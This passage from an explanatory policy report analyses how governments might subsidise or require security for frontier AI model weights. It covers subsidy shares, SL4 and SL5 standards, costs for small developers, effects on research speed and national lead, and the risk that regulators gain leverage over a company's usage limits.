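If the government gives a developer security that it would have bought anyway, the developer may spend less of its own money. In the earlier example, a company with a $400,000 private loss spends $60,000 without government help. If outsiders lose as much as the company does, the best amount for society is $126,274.

| Government help | Cost to the government | Company's own spending | Total spending |
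|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| A little free security | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| A lot of free security | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Half of the company's security bill | $63,137 | $63,137 | $126,274 |

The first $60,000 of free security from the government does nothing to protect outsiders, because the company cuts its own spending by the same amount. Paying half of the company's security bill works better than supplying $100,000 of free security, and it costs the government less. The company then pays only 50 cents for each extra dollar of protection, so it buys more.

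The right share for the government to pay is γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the external cost ratio. This is 50% when γ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. With shares that high, the developer would have little reason to keep costs down, so the government would need to inspect the bills closely.

The government may need to subsidise a smaller share of a programme that the developer must buy whole or not at all. The $5 billion programme is worth $2 billion to the developer and $22 billion to society, so the developer would buy it with a subsidy of slightly more than $3 billion. But the developer has an incentive to claim that it needs more, and the government doesn't know what a theft would cost the company.

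Taxpayers might also object to paying $3 billion to protect a company worth $1 trillion. Unlike a charge, a subsidy makes training a dangerous model more profitable. The government could largely avoid both problems by requiring SL4 at the developer's expense and paying only for the extra protection needed for SL5.

Free help is less likely to replace private spending when the developer couldn't have bought that help. A company can't hire a foreign intelligence service, for example, and a government warning that a state is trying to break in may lead it to spend more on security. Government tests could have the same effect by revealing weaknesses. But if managers assume that the intelligence agencies will stop any serious attack, they may neglect their own defences. Making help conditional on the developer's own security would reduce this risk.

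### Cost, competition and concentrated power

If the sceptics among RAND's experts are right, a law requiring SL5 could cost developers a lot of money without protecting anyone. A government could try the measures at one or two sites and have its own testers attack them before requiring them everywhere.

Standards are also harder on small companies. Security that costs $500 million a year would take less than 1% of the revenue of a developer with $60 billion, but half the revenue of one with $1 billion. Mitch and colleagues report that cybersecurity rules already deter some small firms from defence work. Exempting small companies is the usual answer, and SB 53 partly does so through its $500 million revenue threshold, but this is risky if an exempt company has a frontier model, because a state could steal the model from that company instead. It would be safer to base the requirement on what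 the model can do and help small developers pay for the security.

Strict security may also slow research. A rule that applied to every American developer would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones at home, which was Anthropic's main objection to acting alone. The rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so it could shrink the American lead over them, but so could theft. Suppose an American developer has an eight-month lead and a 50% chance of a theft that would cut it to one month. Its expected lead is 4.5 months. If better security reduces the chance of theft to 20% but slows research enough to cut the lead to six months, the expected lead rises to 5 months. If the slowdown instead cuts the lead to five months, the expected lead falls to 4.2. The national argument for strict security therefore depends on how much it slows research, which developers have only begun to measure.

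Ladish thought weights would be easier to protect if fewer organisations held them, since each extra company gives thieves another target. He suggested a partnership between companies and the state, perhaps with government-guarded data centres or even partial nationalisation. But he worried about a government having sole control of one of the most powerful technologies ever. He also doubted that officials could protect weights alone, because Chinese hackers had stolen plans for the American F-35 fighter and 22 million government personnel records. He thought most of the best defensive engineers worked for technology companies, whose pay the government would struggle to match.

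Even ordinary regulation gives officials some leverage. The Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company places on military use of Claude. If the same department could also close Anthropic's data centres for poor security, the company might feel pressure to relax those limits, which have nothing to do with theft. A civilian regulator and a right to challenge its decisions in court would reduce this danger. The regulator's powers could also be narrow, since an inspector can check who has access to the weights without a say in how the company uses the model.
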